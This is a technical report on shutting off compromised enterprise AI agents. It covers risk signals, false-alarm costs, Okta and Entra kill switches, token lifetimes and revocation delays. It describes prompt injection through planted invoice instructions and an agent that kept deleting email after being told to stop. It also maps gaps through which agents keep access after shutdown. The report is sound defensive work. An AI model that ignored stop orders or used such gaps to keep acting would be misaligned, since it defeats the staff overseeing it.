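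Kasselman and colleagues say that a recipient of a relevant signal should reduce access, for example by ending sessions, discarding stored tokens, removing privileges or rechecking its policy before allowing anything more. The recipient must enforce a revocation or downgrade "without undue delay" and must not keep using stored tokens or decisions that are no longer valid. The draft gives no time limit, so the company should put one in its contracts with application vendors.

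### Custom events for agents

CAEP has no event for an agent that reads far too many invoices. *Real-Time Risk Signals for AI Agent Authorization* (Gupta, 2026) shows how a company could define a custom one. In its worked example, a reconciliation agent that normally reads 15 invoices a minute suddenly reads 847 in 12 seconds. The software that runs the agent sends a custom event to a risk engine, a service that keeps a score from 0 to 100 for each agent.

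The event raises the score from 0 to 45. The agent may read invoices only while its score is below 30, so the gateway refuses the next call. The refusal produces another event, which raises the score to 65. This exceeds the revocation threshold of 60, so the risk engine sends a standard `session-revoked` event. About five seconds pass between detection and lockout, though this figure is illustrative, not measured.

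The example also shows that such scores can be fragile. Gupta's sample code sets the revocation threshold at 80, not 60. At 80, the agent would lose access to invoices but keep its session. The second increase is also questionable, because an innocent agent might retry a call that the gateway had refused. A single false alarm could then lead to revocation without any new evidence. The company should not count refusals caused by its own response.

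Every event in Gupta's design carries a signature, so an agent can't lower its own score with a forged message. But signatures don't help if an attacker controls the software that sends the events, since the attacker can stop sending them. The gateway or the payment service should report independently.

Custom events work only between systems programmed to handle them, and even small differences in format can cause errors. For example, Gupta's sample gives the time in milliseconds, but CAEP uses seconds, so a receiver that follows CAEP would date the event more than 50,000 years in the future. A company can limit the problem by sending custom events only to its own risk engine, which then sends standard events to all other systems, as Gupta's does.

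### Matching the response to the evidence

A company can respond in stages, and the right stage depends on how likely a compromise is, how fast losses could grow and how much the response would disrupt. For the accounts-payable agent, the stages might look like this:

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log | One unusual event with a common harmless cause | Sign-ins double on the last day of the month |
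| Alert | An event that nobody can explain from the records | The agent asks for payroll files |
| Reduce permissions | Signs that the agent is misusing one ability it can do without for a while | It changes five suppliers' bank details in an hour |
| Require approval | Doubt about actions that a person is able to check | The next run includes payments to three of those accounts |
| Suspend | A serious chance of compromise, with losses growing while staff investigate | Payments to new accounts continue at 2 a.m. and nobody is available |
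| Shut off | Confirmed compromise, or an act with no plausible innocent cause | The supplier says it never changed its bank |

Suspension here means a temporary block that staff can lift quickly, while shutting the agent off removes all its access until someone has investigated and repaired the cause. The company can skip stages. If the supplier's phone call is the first sign of trouble, the company should shut the agent off straight away.

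The gateway or the payment service has to apply most of the middle stages, because the identity provider's control is too coarse. According to Microsoft's guidance, the only condition Conditional Access supports for agents is the agent's risk level.

Because of approval fatigue, an alert shouldn't send all 200 payments in a run to the clerk. It would be better to hold only the payments to recently changed accounts, and to suspend the others briefly if there is real doubt about them.

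Slowing an agent down is another option. ServiceNow has announced controls on AI spending that include alerting, then throttling, then blocking, according to Help Net Security's *ServiceNow gives AI agents a passport* (2026). The same idea could work for security. A limit of five payments an hour would let urgent invoices through while capping what a thief could take before someone investigates.

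ServiceNow proposes a separate set of responses for agents that stray outside their authorised scope. Its AI Passport is a signed credential that states what an agent may do. If the agent departs from it, the company can redirect it, restrict it, reconnect it with the right context or, if necessary, terminate it. Bhakti Pitre, a ServiceNow vice president, argued in September that a kill switch should not be a simple on-off button. *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026) reports two of her examples. An agent that stops producing results may need only a pause and an investigation. But if an agent authorised to give 10% discounts starts giving 100% after a prompt injection, she would "pull the plug".

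The discount is a good reason to stop the agent, but it also shows that a control was missing. If 10% was the limit, the sales system should have refused any higher discount. That refusal would have been the signal, and the company would have lost nothing while it decided what to do.

More broadly, Pitre argues that whoever stops an agent needs to know which business processes depend on it. ServiceNow says it can map these connections. Whoever makes the decision should consider the harm from a wrongful stop as well as the harm from a fraud. Stopping the accounts-payable agent on a quiet Wednesday might take up an hour of a clerk's time, but stopping it on the day before a holiday could leave dozens of suppliers unpaid.

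### Eleven false alarms for every compromise

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when compromises are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 1,000 agents and that attackers compromise one of them each day. The detector flags 90% of compromised agents and 1% of the others. On an average day, it will flag

- 1 × 90% = 0.9 compromised agents, and
- 999 × 1% = 9.99 good agents.

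That is about 11 good agents for each bad one, so a flagged agent has only a one-in-twelve chance of being compromised.

Let *M* be the loss that an automatic shutdown prevents when the agent really is compromised, and *W* the cost of wrongly stopping a good one. Shutting off every flagged agent saves 0.9 × *M* a day and costs 9.99 × *W*. It pays only if

*M* > 11.1 × *W*

If a wrongful stop costs £300, the shutdown has to prevent a loss of more than £3,330 to be worthwhile. Stopping an agent that can redirect £50,000 of supplier payments easily meets that threshold, but stopping one that summarises meetings probably doesn't.

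But *M* isn't always the whole £50,000, because without automatic shutdown, a person would usually investigate the alert. During the day, an analyst might do so within half an hour. If a thief could take £2,000 in that time, automatic shutdown prevents a loss of only £2,000, which is less than £3,330, so the company should wait for the analyst. At night, the analyst might not see the alert for seven hours, and the thief could take most of the £50,000, so the same alert justifies automatic shutdown. The analyst may wrongly clear a compromised agent, but she would probably make the same mistake when deciding whether to restart it, so this affects both options about equally.

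The assumption of one compromise a day is pessimistic. If attackers compromise one agent a month, the detector flags about 333 good agents for each bad one, and shutting down the bad one has to prevent £100,000 in losses to justify stops that cost £300 each. Fleets may also grow. The company LTM told Help Net Security that it has deployed 1,500 agents, and SC Media cites a Gartner forecast of more than 150,000 in an enterprise by 2028. With 150,000 agents, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 1,500 false alarms a day.

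Reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection. If the detector in the original example caught 99% of compromises, there would still be about 10 false alarms for each real one. If it kept its 90% detection rate but flagged only 0.1% of good agents, the ratio would be about 1.1 to 1.

Combining signals is one way to get there. Suppose the company automatically stops an agent only if it is flagged and has just paid a recently changed account. If such a payment appears in 80% of real compromises and 5% of false alarms, the company will automatically stop 0.72 compromised agents and 0.5 good ones a day, so most automatic stops would be correct. The other 9.7 flagged agents go to an analyst, who would need almost two and a half hours to review them at 15 minutes each. The second signal helps only if it adds information that the first doesn't. At the end of the month, for example,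 a spike in payments would add little to a spike in sign-ins, since the same busy day causes both.

Microsoft gives no detection or false-alarm rate for its agent detections. Its deployment guidance says the blocking policy leaves legitimate agents unaffected, but any false alarm would block a legitimate agent. The guidance recommends starting in report-only mode, where Entra records what the policy would have done without blocking anything. After a month, the company can investigate the agents the policy would have blocked and estimate the policy's false-alarm rate.

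Report-only mode can't show the detection rate, because nobody knows which compromises the detector missed. To measure that rate, the company has to stage compromises itself. Its security staff could copy a test agent's credentials to another machine and request unusual files, or plant instructions in an invoice, and see whether an alarm follows. The invoice test is particularly important for the accounts-payable agent, since the most likely fraud involving that agent may look normal at sign-in.

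### Automatic or human-triggered shutdown

The best argument for automatic shutdown is speed. An agent can make dozens of payments while an analyst is reading the alert, and fraud can happen outside office hours. A person may also hesitate to stop something the business relies on, especially after a week of false alarms.

People can use information that isn't in the signal. The analyst can check whether it is the end of the month, ask the clerk about a new task, or phone the supplier. If she can settle the matter in five minutes, she may prevent many wrongful stops at little risk.

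Automatic shutdown also gives outsiders a way to stop an agent. Anyone who can email an invoice could plant instructions in it that send the accounts-payable agent looking for payroll files. Each attempt would fail, but a policy that shut off agents after failed attempts would stop payments to every supplier. In that case, quarantining the invoice and restarting the run might be better than disabling the agent.

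A faulty detector could do more damage. If an update made every agent's behaviour look unusual, an automatic policy might stop hundreds of them in minutes. The company could limit automatic stops to, for example, 20 an hour and have a person decide on any beyond that. But a real attack on a blueprint shared by many agents could also make them all look unusual, so the limit shouldn't apply to agents that move money.

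Current products differ in how far they automate the response. Microsoft's managed policy automatically blocks high-risk agent identities. Okta relies on an administrator to activate its kill switch, which runtime signals don't trigger. ServiceNow has announced that its control tower can shut down agents in real time if they exceed their authorised scope, a goal that Techzine calls technically very challenging.

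For most agents, it makes sense to automate the responses that are easy to reverse and leave full shutdown to a person. As soon as an alarm sounds, the gateway could hold the accounts-payable agent's payments and alert the analyst. If she doesn't respond within 15 minutes, the identity provider would suspend the agent, but she would still decide whether to shut it off completely. An unanswered alert would then lead to the safer outcome, as an unanswered approval request does.

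A few events justify automatic shutdown without this delay. If the agent tries to raise its own payment limit, which it has no reason to do, waiting for an explanation gains little. The same is true if it uses a decoy credential, which the company plants in the agent's environment and which no legitimate task needs. Because these alarms are rarely false, automatic shutdown can pass the cost test even when the possible loss is modest.

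### Linking ServiceNow and Okta

The product that detects a problem often can't cut off the agent's access. Pitre said in September that ServiceNow is working with Okta to secure agents' session tokens and identities, Anthony reports. Okta is also a founding member of ServiceNow's Control Tower Alliance, through which ServiceNow promises customers pretested integrations.

The two companies' products suggest a natural division of work. ServiceNow records what an agent is for and which processes depend on it, and Okta issues the agent's tokens. If ServiceNow's software detected that the accounts-payable agent had exceeded its scope, it could send Okta a request to revoke the tokens, and Okta could notify the payment service through CAEP.

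Such a request can do only what Okta's controls allow. With the manual switch that Okta documents, an administrator would still have to act on the request. Okta plans a broader switch that will revoke active tokens and end sessions when someone deactivates an agent, according to SC Media. Until that is available, a company shouldn't assume that an alert in ServiceNow ends the agent's access.

The link between ServiceNow and Okta also needs protection, because anyone who controls it could disable the company's agents. ServiceNow's account in Okta should have permission to suspend agents but not to change their access or restart them. After ServiceNow sends a suspension request, the gateway should watch for further calls from the agent and alert the analyst if any get through, because sending the request doesn't prove that it worked.

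## Shutting off an agent

To shut off an agent, a company has to find and close every route by which it has access. Okta has a "deactivate" control for this, and Microsoft Entra has one called "disable". Neither control stops everything an agent can do, and what keeps running depends on how the agent gets its access.

### Okta's kill switch

In March, Okta (2026) announced a kill switch called Universal Logout for AI Agents. If an agent strayed from its task, Okta could "instantly revoke all access tokens" and end its access across the whole company. Okta warned in the announcement that features not yet available might arrive late or not at all.

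The product that went on sale on April 30 did less. Okta's April 2026 datasheet describes manual deactivation as an instant kill switch that prevents new token requests and future authorizations, but doesn't mention the tokens an agent already has. According to Okta's support note, as it stood in June, those tokens stay valid until they expire unless an administrator explicitly revokes them. So "instant" was accurate only for the block on new tokens, because a deactivated agent could keep its access through the tokens it already had.

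The support note also lists three things the administrator must disable by hand: the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the associated authorization server. In a blog post from around the same time, Okta described the kill switch as "a single action" in its admin console. Someone who had read only the blog post might deactivate the record in an emergency and leave the other two on. Disabling the authorization server may also cut off other agents that get their tokens from it. A company can avoid this by giving the agents that move money their own authorization server.

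In September, Okta announced the broader switch, which is meant to cover active tokens too. Its gateway for agents became generally available the same month, but Okta's list of new features through October 2026 does not include the switch.

Okta released part of the plan on December 2. Releasebot's *Okta Identity Engine Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of Okta's notes, describes a Runtime Kill Switch for agents linked to the gateway. When an administrator deactivates one of these agents, the gateway stops accepting its requests, usually within seconds. The release went first to Okta's preview environments, where customers can test new versions before production. The previous version moved from preview to production in about two weeks.

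Okta's current documentation says that deactivating an agent blocks its unexpired tokens if the agent routes through a gateway, but does not say the same of other agents. As with approvals held at a gateway, the switch is reliable only if the payment service refuses calls that bypass the gateway.

### Disabling agents in Microsoft Entra

In Entra, an administrator can disable a particular agent or blueprint, or use Conditional Access policies to block whole categories of agents across the company.

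Disabling one agent identity stops it from getting tokens but keeps its record, so staff can still see what it was and who was responsible for it. This is usually the right choice when one agent misbehaves. Disabling the blueprint is for problems that affect every agent created from it, such as a stolen credential, because the blueprint holds the credentials its agents use. Microsoft's instructions don't cover what happens to agents already running when an administrator disables their blueprint. A company that plans to rely on this should first try it on a test blueprint with two or three harmless agents.

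The three tenant-wide policies each match one access pattern. (A tenant is a company's own section of Entra.)

| Control | What it stops at the accounts-payable agent | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the agent identity | New tokens for this agent | Other agents, and work under tokens it already has |
| Disable the blueprint | New tokens for all agents of this kind, if the test confirms it | Agents from other blueprints, and work under existing tokens |
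| Block all agent identities | The overnight run, under the agent's own identity | Work through the agent's user account, and work for a signed-in clerk |
| Block all agents' user accounts | Access to the supplier mailbox and the team chat | The overnight run, and work for a signed-in clerk |
| Block users from signing in to agents | The clerk's sessions with the agent | The overnight run, the mailbox, and calls between agents |

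An administrator who wants to stop all agents needs all three policies. According to Microsoft, a policy for "all users" leaves out agents' user accounts. A policy aimed at a blueprint covers the agent identities built from it but also leaves out their user accounts.

The policy on user sign-ins may also not stop an agent immediately. It blocks people from getting new tokens for the agent, but if the clerk signed in ten minutes earlier, the agent already has her token and might still exchange it for one that the finance system accepts. Microsoft says the policy blocks agents from acting on users' behalf, but a company should test whether that includes sessions already under way.

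Even together, the policies don't cover older agents that Entra records as ordinary applications, or agents that use API keys. An administrator has to find the older agents separately and disable them as applications. Conditional Access doesn't apply in a tenant that uses "security defaults", Microsoft's basic package of protections.

Microsoft's instructions have administrators create each Conditional Access policy in report-only mode, which blocks nothing. An administrator who first follows the steps during an attack could finish them and wrongly believe the agents had stopped. The company should create the policies in advance and practise switching them on. It should also check who has the necessary roles, since disabling an agent requires the Agent ID Administrator role and managing the policies requires the Conditional Access Administrator role.

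A tenant-wide block can break Microsoft's own agents, including those in Security Copilot, which security staff may be using to investigate the incident. Microsoft also warns that blocking agent identities may push teams to build agents as generic applications, which are harder to tell apart from other software. This second risk matters mainly if the block lasts for weeks.

Labels let administrators shut off a group of agents, rather than just one or all of them. In Entra, administrators can attach custom attributes to agent identities and apply a policy to every identity with a given attribute. The invented company could label every agent that can move money and keep a policy ready that blocks only those agents. The policy would automatically cover new agents with the label, but the agents' user accounts would need a separate policy.

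### Why Conditional Access mostly allows or blocks

For a person, Conditional Access has many options between allowing and blocking a sign-in. If a clerk signs in from an unfamiliar place, Entra can require her to enter a code from her phone or use a company laptop. This check stops a thief who has only her password but lets the clerk keep working.

An agent working under its own identity cannot pass such a check. *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra* (Farooque, 2026) explains that agents authenticate with machine credentials and can't use a fingerprint, answer a prompt or complete a second sign-in step. When Farooque, who works at Microsoft, wrote the post in January, "block" was the only access control available for agents.

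There are now two exceptions. A Microsoft preview feature can require a compliant device or network for agents' user accounts on managed machines, such as Windows 365 cloud PCs. In delegated access, a person signs in, so Entra can require a second factor from her before the agent starts. Neither helps much with the overnight run, where the agent has no user account and nobody has signed in.

Farooque also writes that blocking a high-risk agent's tokens immediately stops it from acting, but this is true only if the agent needs a new token for its next action.

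### An agent that ignores an order to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, described on X how an agent had started deleting email from her inbox. The agent was built on the open-source program OpenClaw and ran on a computer in her home. She told it from her phone to stop, but it kept deleting email until she ran to the computer and stopped it there. She had earlier told it to ask before acting, and she thought it had lost that instruction when the software condensed its long context.

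A message telling an agent to stop is only more text for the model. The agent's software may not pass it on until the current round of work ends, the model may misread it, and an attacker's planted instructions may contradict it. All of this can happen without the agent deliberately resisting shutdown.

Revocation takes effect at the service the agent connects to, so it can work even if the agent's software never receives a stop order or the model doesn't follow it. If Yue had revoked the agent's access at her mail service, and the service had stopped accepting its token, any further delete requests would have failed.

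A company can also check its logs to confirm that the gateway is blocking a deactivated agent. Okta's 2026 developer release notes describe a log entry, added in November, that appears when the gateway denies a request because an administrator deactivated the agent after it got its token. Staff can match the entry to the record of the deactivation. Repeated entries mean that the agent, or someone with its token, is still sending requests.

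An empty log is weaker evidence. The agent may have stopped, but its token may also have expired, in which case the gateway refuses the request without making this entry. Or the agent may be reaching the application by another route.

### What keeps running after revocation

The agent's program keeps running after revocation, and it may not need access to other systems to do damage. Okta's March announcement says OpenClaw can run commands on a user's machine, access its files and keep long-term memory. An agent with those abilities can delete a folder without a token. It may also have written a script and scheduled it to run every morning, which will continue after the agent's process ends. Whoever manages the computer has to look for both the agent's process and any scripts it scheduled.

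According to Okta, deleting an agent from the directory removes only Okta's record and leaves the agent in place on the platform that hosts it. Deletion also makes an incident harder to investigate, so staff should deactivate the agent and keep its record.

Another way to stop a running agent is to cut it off from its language model. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, lets an administrator quarantine an agent that its monitoring has flagged. Quarantine blocks the agent from every model proxy (a service that passes requests to a model) with MuleSoft's kill-switch policy. Without a model, the agent can't choose its next action, though its software may still finish an action the model has already chosen. An agent that can reach a model without using one of these proxies could keep running.

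**Queued and running jobs.** Platforms handle work in progress differently. Microsoft's *Disable an agent* describes a command on its Azure AI platform that refuses new sessions but lets active ones finish. That suits planned maintenance, because it leaves fewer tasks half done. It would be a poor way to stop a fraud, because an active session could still make its remaining payments. On ServiceNow's platform, an administrator may have to end the job directly. A post on ServiceNow Community, the company's user forum, recommends first cancelling the agent's task on screen and, if it stays "in progress", terminating the agent's jobs from the list of active transactions.

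Shutting off an agent does not stop queued work that it has already handed to another system. If the accounts-payable agent submitted a batch on Tuesday for payment on Friday, the payment service will pay it on Friday even if the agent no longer exists, and only the payment service can cancel it.

**Sub-agents.** An agent may have passed part of its task to other agents. Suppose the accounts-payable agent asks a second agent to chase missing purchase orders by email. The second agent has its own identity and tokens, so even after the first agent is shut off, it can keep sending emails based on what that agent told it. If an attacker's instructions reached the first agent, it may have passed them on with the task.

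Okta lets administrators define which agents may call which others, so the company can check those permissions to see where to look. An administrator can also remove the suspect agent from another agent's list of permitted callers, which deletes the matching connection, according to Okta's *Update AI agents*. This prevents new requests between the two agents but doesn't cancel tasks the second agent has already accepted. Staff can trace those tasks using tokens that record the chain of delegation. In one type of token exchange, Okta now records up to five service applications in the chain.

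**Copied keys.** Deactivating an agent in Okta doesn't change its credentials. A thief who has copied the private key that the agent uses to authenticate can't use it while the agent is inactive, but can use it again once someone reactivates the agent. Staff should therefore replace the key before they reactivate the agent. Okta won't let an administrator deactivate an agent's only key, so they have to add the new key before deactivating the old one.

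Keys for other systems are a bigger problem because they work without the agent's identity. Staff should assume that a compromised agent has leaked every password and API key it could read, and replace each one in the application that issued it. Orchid Security, which sells identity software, reported that two-thirds of nonhuman accounts exist only inside applications, beyond the reach of standard identity tools, according to SC Media's *Orchid Security adds AI agent controls to identity platform* (2026). Orchid has an interest in reporting a high figure, but even if the true figure were much lower, the directory would not list everything staff need to replace.

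The list is shorter if a gateway held the keys for the agent, as Okta says its own does in *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise*. A compromised agent could still misuse the gateway while it had access, but it would have no keys to leak.

**Half-finished transactions.** An agent that loses access halfway through a task can't finish or undo what it started. For example, an agent might pay a supplier's €4,200 invoice and lose access before marking it as paid. The finance system still lists the invoice as due, so a clerk may pay it again. If the agent marks the invoice as paid first and loses access before sending the money, the supplier gets nothing, even though the invoice looks paid.

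Neither record is reliable by itself, so staff have to compare the finance system with the payment service item by item, starting from shortly before the shutdown. The company can make this easier when it builds the agent by including the invoice number in every payment and having the payment service refuse a second payment for the same invoice, so that the clerk's mistake doesn't result in a double payment.

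### Stopping the agent or restricting it

In its June blog post, Okta advises companies to use the kill switch freely. A company doesn't need to confirm that an agent is compromised, because a misconfiguration or a puzzling action is reason enough to deactivate it and investigate. This is good advice for an agent that summarises meetings, but less so for one that pays suppliers on the day before a holiday, when a needless stop does real harm.

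Both products also let an administrator remove only part of an agent's access. In Okta, an administrator can deactivate the accounts-payable agent's connection to the payment service and leave its connection to the finance system active. The administrator can also restrict what a connection permits. For example, the agent could be allowed to draft payments but not release them, if the application defines those permissions separately. Deactivating the payment tool's own record would cut off every agent that uses the tool, so it makes sense only if the tool itself is the problem.

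Entra can shut off an agent entirely, but a policy can also refuse the agent tokens for the payment service while still allowing them for the finance system. In both Entra and Okta, tokens the agent already has may keep working after the change. Okta documents a block on unexpired tokens for deactivated agents, but documents no such block when only one connection is shut off.

Restricting an agent's access works well when staff know what went wrong and the fault affects only one of its abilities. Suppose an agent starts reading euro amounts as pounds. It pays the wrong amounts, but it can still usefully match invoices to orders, and no attacker is directing it. Once staff remove its access to the payment service, it can do little harm.

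Stolen credentials are different, because a thief who can't make payments may try something else. Let *r* be the chance that the trouble extends to the access left open, *H* the harm it would do there, and *S* the extra cost of a full stop. A full stop is better when

*r* × *H* > *S*

Suppose a restricted agent keeps its access to supplier records, and a leak of those records would cost £40,000 (all figures here are invented). For the currency error, the chance of a leak might be 1%, which makes the expected harm £400. Stopping the agent completely might cost £300 more than restricting it on a quiet Wednesday, which makes the two options nearly equal, but £3,000 more on the day before a holiday, which makes restriction clearly better. If there are signs of stolen credentials, the chance of a leak might be 50% and the expected harm £20,000, so the company should stop the agent completely on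 either day.

These figures are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. With stolen credentials, the chance of a leak would have to be below 7.5% for restriction to be the better choice on the day before the holiday.

Staff can also keep the process going by hand while the agent is stopped. If 15 of the 200 invoices due are urgent and a clerk needs four minutes to pay each one, she can pay the urgent ones in an hour. That removes most of the £3,000 cost of stopping the agent and makes the case for a full stop much stronger. She can do this only if she still has permission to make payments and remembers how, which is another reason for staff to do the agent's job now and then.

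Some agents work too fast or handle too much for people to take over. For those, the company should design a reduced mode in advance, such as a fixed set of rules that ordinary software can follow without a model. An administrator can then shut off the agent and leave the essential part of its work running.

### Shutting off the accounts-payable agent

Suppose the packaging supplier has confirmed that it never changed its bank details, and the company decides on a full stop. The steps below stop the loss of money first and leave the slower work until the agent can no longer act.

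1. **Hold the payments.** A treasurer tells the payment service to hold everything the agent has submitted, including batches dated for later in the week. This works whichever token, key or account the agent used.
2. **Disable the identity.** In Okta, the administrator deactivates the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server. In Entra, she disables the agent identity, or the blueprint if other agents of the same kind may be affected.
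3. **Close the other ways in.** She disables the user account that gives the agent its mailbox, and ends the clerk's sessions with the agent. If the clerk's own account may be compromised, she blocks that too.
4. **Revoke the tokens.** She revokes the agent's access and refresh tokens and asks the finance system, the mail service and the payment service to end its sessions. An application that can't do this should block the agent by name.
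5. **End the program.** The platform team saves the agent's logs and memory, then ends its process, turns off the overnight schedule and cancels any queued jobs. If they did this first, an attacker with a copied token could carry on from another machine.
6. **Follow the delegated work.** They find every agent that received a task from this one since the forged email arrived. They suspend those that can move money or send files, and cancel the tasks given to the rest.
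7. **Replace the keys.** Each application's administrator cancels any key or password that the agent could read. The old payment key from the developer's trial belongs at the top of the list, and if anyone knows it still works, its cancellation belongs in step 1.
8. **Check that the agent has stopped.** An analyst makes a harmless request with one of the agent's old tokens at each application and confirms that it fails. She also watches the gateway and the applications for further attempts.
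9. **Sort out the unfinished work.** The clerk compares the held payments with the invoices and the supplier records, and restores the bank details that the agent changed. She pays the urgent invoices by hand, after phoning any supplier whose account changed in the past 90 days on the number the company had before the change.

Several people can work at once, and steps 2 to 4 shouldn't wait if the treasurer is slow to answer. Step 9 may take days. None of these controls affect a payment that left before step 1, so the treasurer should call the bank about it as soon as the hold is in place.

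## How long an agent can act after shutdown is ordered

Four delays separate an agent's first harmful act from the loss of its access:

1. **Detection** lasts from the first harmful act to the alert.
2. **Decision** lasts from the alert to the order to shut the agent off.
3. **Delivery** lasts from the order until an application learns of it and starts to refuse the agent.
4. **Remaining token life** lasts from the order until the agent's access token expires.

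Delivery and remaining token life overlap, so access to an application ends after the shorter of the two. The whole delay is therefore

detection + decision + min(delivery, remaining token life)

If an application never receives revocations, the agent keeps its access until its token expires. The accounts-payable agent has a separate token for each application, so it can lose access to the mailbox within a few seconds but keep access to the payment service for an hour.

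The formula assumes that the identity provider stops issuing tokens as soon as an administrator gives the order. If stopping takes two minutes, the agent could get a new token in the second minute and use it until it expires.

### Why a token outlives the account behind it

Applications can verify Entra's self-contained access tokens without contacting Entra, so they normally don't learn that an administrator has disabled an account. According to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the German security company ERNW, a token can keep working for up to 90 minutes afterward, even if the administrator has also revoked the user's refresh tokens.

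Other identity providers can issue a reference token, a string the application can interpret only by querying the issuer. OAuth calls this check introspection. Entra doesn't offer it because Microsoft considers an extra request for every call too much overhead. If 1,000 agents each made two calls a second, the issuer would have to handle 2,000 checks a second. An application could reduce the load by caching each result for five minutes, but a revoked token might then work for another five minutes.

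OAuth also has a standard request for revoking a token, but Entra doesn't support it. According to ERNW, the request goes only to the issuer anyway.

A gateway can check every call without changing the applications. It keeps a list of blocked agents and refuses their calls, even if their tokens are still valid. The administrator has to update that list when she disables an agent, unless the products do it automatically, as Okta's now do.

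### Continuous Access Evaluation

Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) can end access early without a check on every call. It builds on the CAEP standard. When something serious happens to a user's account, Entra notifies the participating applications, which then refuse that user's tokens even if they haven't expired. Microsoft lists five events that trigger a notice:

- An administrator disables or deletes the account.
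- Someone changes or resets its password.
- An administrator turns on multifactor authentication for the user.
- An administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens.
- Entra ID Protection detects a high risk for the user.

The refusal sends the user's software back to Entra for a new token, and Entra checks again whether to issue one. Older software can't handle this kind of refusal, so a program has to declare in its token request that it can.

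Few applications support CAE. Microsoft's documentation lists Exchange Online, SharePoint Online, Teams and Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches much of the data in Microsoft 365. ERNW requested tokens for hundreds of Microsoft's own services and found the CAE marker in 33 of the 740 it could inspect. Power BI and Azure DevOps had it, but Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, which holds passwords and keys, did not. Other companies can't add CAE to their applications because Microsoft has no public interface for it, although Microsoft's network product Global Secure Access offers some indirect protection. If the invented company's finance system and payment service come from other vendors, CAE probably can't protect them, though it can protect the agent's mailbox and team chat.

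Even at a participating application, CAE applies only if the program requesting the token asks for a CAE token. ERNW saw Microsoft's own programs regularly request ordinary tokens where CAE tokens were available. A thief with a stolen refresh token can also request ordinary tokens, unless Entra has tied the refresh token to a device. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) found CAE tokens in use at only three applications in 30 days of sign-ins at one small organisation.

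The time until an application refuses a token varies with the application and the event. ERNW tested each combination three times, so its measurements below are only a rough guide.

| Event | Source | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The user moves outside an allowed range of network addresses | Microsoft and ERNW | None |
| Most account events, at SharePoint Online and Teams | ERNW | Usually 10 to 40 seconds |
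| Most account events, at Exchange Online | ERNW | Often up to 5 minutes |
| Most account events, at Microsoft Graph | ERNW | A few seconds to several minutes |
| Entra detects a high user risk | ERNW | Often 2 to 5 minutes |
| Any of the five account events | Microsoft | Up to 15 minutes |
| An administrator changes a Conditional Access policy or a group's membership | Microsoft | Up to a day, or two hours in some cases |

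Switching on a Conditional Access policy to stop agents blocks new tokens, but Exchange Online might not apply the policy to existing sessions until the next day (last row). Microsoft advises administrators who need an immediate effect to revoke the user's sessions as well.

CAE can also lengthen the exposure. Microsoft lets CAE tokens last up to 28 hours because it relies on events to end them sooner when necessary. If someone steals a token and nobody notices, no event occurs and the token can work for more than a day. Only 7 of the 33 services in ERNW's sample issued such long tokens. For people, an administrator can restore the usual token lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes by setting a sign-in frequency in Conditional Access, but in January 2026 Farooque listed that setting as unsupported for agents.

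### Whether CAE covers agents

Microsoft documents CAE for some workload identities, which belong to software instead of people, but doesn't confirm that it covers agent identities.

For workload identities, continuous access evaluation (CAE) works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. It covers the service principals of a company's own business applications but not managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft manages. It is triggered when an administrator disables or deletes the service principal, or when Entra ID Protection rates it as high risk. The developer has to opt in. An administrator can also end a service principal's access by marking it as compromised, provided its tokens have the CAE marker, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026).

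In its guidance on Conditional Access for agents, Microsoft says that some resources support CAE for specific events, but not which kinds of agent access this includes. Its instructions for disabling an agent identity don't cover tokens the agent already has. The likely answer depends on how the agent got its access:

- **Its own identity.** Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026), a set of project notes, describes an agent identity as a type of service principal. The workload rules might therefore apply to it, but only at Microsoft Graph.
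- **A user account.** The notes describe an agent's user account as a type of user, so the five user events might apply.
- **Delegated access.** The clerk is the token's subject, so disabling her account should end the token at a participating application. Disabling the agent might not, because it isn't one of the five user events.

*Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a May 2024 test in which Michev signed in to Graph through a Microsoft tool and then deleted the tool's service principal. The token kept working for almost a day. Blocking the user ended the access after a delay. Microsoft may have changed this since, but until a company has tested it, staff should revoke the user's sessions whenever they disable an agent that works on that user's behalf.

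Agents may get shorter-lived tokens than people. When Compass Security (2026) obtained Graph tokens for two agent identities in May, one lasted just under 10 minutes and the other just under 20. Compass didn't explain the difference, and two tokens are too few to base plans on. A company can find the lifetime of its own agents' tokens in the response that delivers them.

### From 85 minutes to 25

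Suppose the accounts-payable agent starts misbehaving and makes two calls a second. The company takes 10 minutes to detect the problem and 15 to decide on a shutdown, and the order takes another 15 to be delivered. The delivery delay matches the longest Microsoft gives for CAE, and the other times are invented.

| How the agent's access ends | Delay after the order | Total delay | Calls made |
|---|---|---|---|
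| A fresh 60-minute token expires | 60 minutes | 85 minutes | 10,200 |
| The application receives a revocation | 15 minutes | 40 minutes | 4,800 |
| A gateway or the issuer checks every call | Almost none | 25 minutes | 3,000 |

With the 60-minute token, the agent makes 7,200 of the 10,200 calls after being ordered to stop. The table assumes a fresh token because the agent may have renewed it just before the order. If the token were halfway through its life, the total would be 55 minutes.

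Checking every call eliminates the delay after the shutdown order, but the agent has already made 3,000 calls by then. To reduce that number, the company has to detect the problem sooner or decide faster. If the gateway automatically held the agent's calls as soon as the alert sounded, the agent would make 1,200 calls, all before the alert.

The number of calls is a poor measure of the loss because most may be harmless lookups. With a limit of five payments an hour, the agent could make about seven payments in 85 minutes or two in 25 minutes, so the company could tolerate a slow shutdown much more easily.

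### PocketOS and Replit

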